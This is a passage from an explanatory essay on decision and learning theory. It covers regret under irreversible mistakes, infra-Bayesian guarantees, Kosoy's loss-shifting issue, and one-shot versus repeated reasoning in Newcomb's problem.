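Learning by trial and error is dangerous if one mistake can do permanent harm. No learner can then guarantee low regret, as in the example of the host who lets the player's first choice settle every later round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that ordinary learning theory has the same problem and that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve it. Infra-Bayesian guarantees cover only hypotheses that the agent can learn without such risks. The theory of bounded inductive rationality doesn't protect against such mistakes either. Its guarantee concerns the options that the agent actually has in each round, so an agent that ruined itself while testing a hypothesis could still satisfy the guarantee by choosing well among its remaining options.

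Comparing whole policies can also take far more computation than comparing actions. With 30 situations and two actions in each, a Q-learner needs 60 values, but there are over a billion policies that don't randomise. The best infra-Bayesian policy is usually impractical to compute, so researchers look for policies with low regret instead. The auction takes less computation, needing only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. But its guarantees hold only in the long run and don't limit how long the agent will take to learn.

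Preparing for the worst case can produce strange behaviour as well as excessive caution. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns, and otherwise expects the worst that its hypotheses allow. If several good things happen that none of its hypotheses can explain, it has no plan for the situation and may touch the stove. Adding hypotheses that explain most of the good events would prevent this, but nobody has shown which hypotheses would be enough. *Performance guarantees* concludes that the guarantees proved so far are weak, but better than those of classical learning theory when the agent's hypotheses don't include the true world.

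Adding the same amount to every loss can also change which policy Kosoy's rule recommends. If we subtract 1 from each loss in Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a loss of −0.999 and two-boxing a loss of 0. Removed histories still count as 0, so both policies now have a worst case of 0, and the rule no longer favours one-boxing. Kosoy acknowledges this dependence and suggests that it may be unavoidable because learning needs losses to have fixed limits, but she hasn't worked out an argument. She also describes a version without the dependence, but thinks it is incompatible with learning because its recommendations can change abruptly when probabilities change only slightly.

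### Whether a long record bears on a single choice

Causal decision theorists can accept all these results and still take both boxes if they face Newcomb's problem once, on the grounds that the problem rewards irrationality. *Functional Decision Theory* considers a comparison with a problem designed to reward people for using "alphabetical decision theory". It replies that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the player will take, not to how the player decides, so a one-boxer can get the million whatever their reason for one-boxing.

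This reply shows that the problem doesn't single out a particular theory, but not that a player whose boxes are already full or empty gains anything by leaving $1,000 behind.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks instead which theory a policy-maker should promote. Suppose that switching the whole population from evidential to causal decision theory would raise the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing by Δ. Causal decision theory then gives a higher average payoff exactly when

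Δ < (amount in the transparent box) ÷ (possible amount in the opaque box)

With the usual amounts of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, promoting a theory doesn't change the predictions, so Δ is 0 and promoting causal decision theory earns $1,000 more. If Δ is 0.5, promoting evidential decision theory earns $499,000 more. A causal decision theorist can agree with this, because the promotion comes before the prediction.

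Kosoy would ask how a player facing the problem only once could know that the predictor is reliable. The player must have learned this from some experience, perhaps of meeting many predictors, which would also have taught them that one-boxers find the money. A two-boxer can answer that the same experience fits either the claim that choosing one box causes the box to be full or the claim that something earlier causes both.

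An experiment could separate these claims. Suppose that on some days, after the predictor has filled or emptied the box, a coin toss he can't foresee decides which boxes the player takes. On those days the contents don't depend on the coin, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. A two-boxer would say this shows what taking both boxes does every day. Someone who follows the law of effect would say that the coin days are a different kind of problem, and that on days when the player decides, taking one box has always been followed by more money. Oesterheld's rule is to repeat what worked in problems with a similar structure, so what a player following it should do depends on whether the coin days count as similar.
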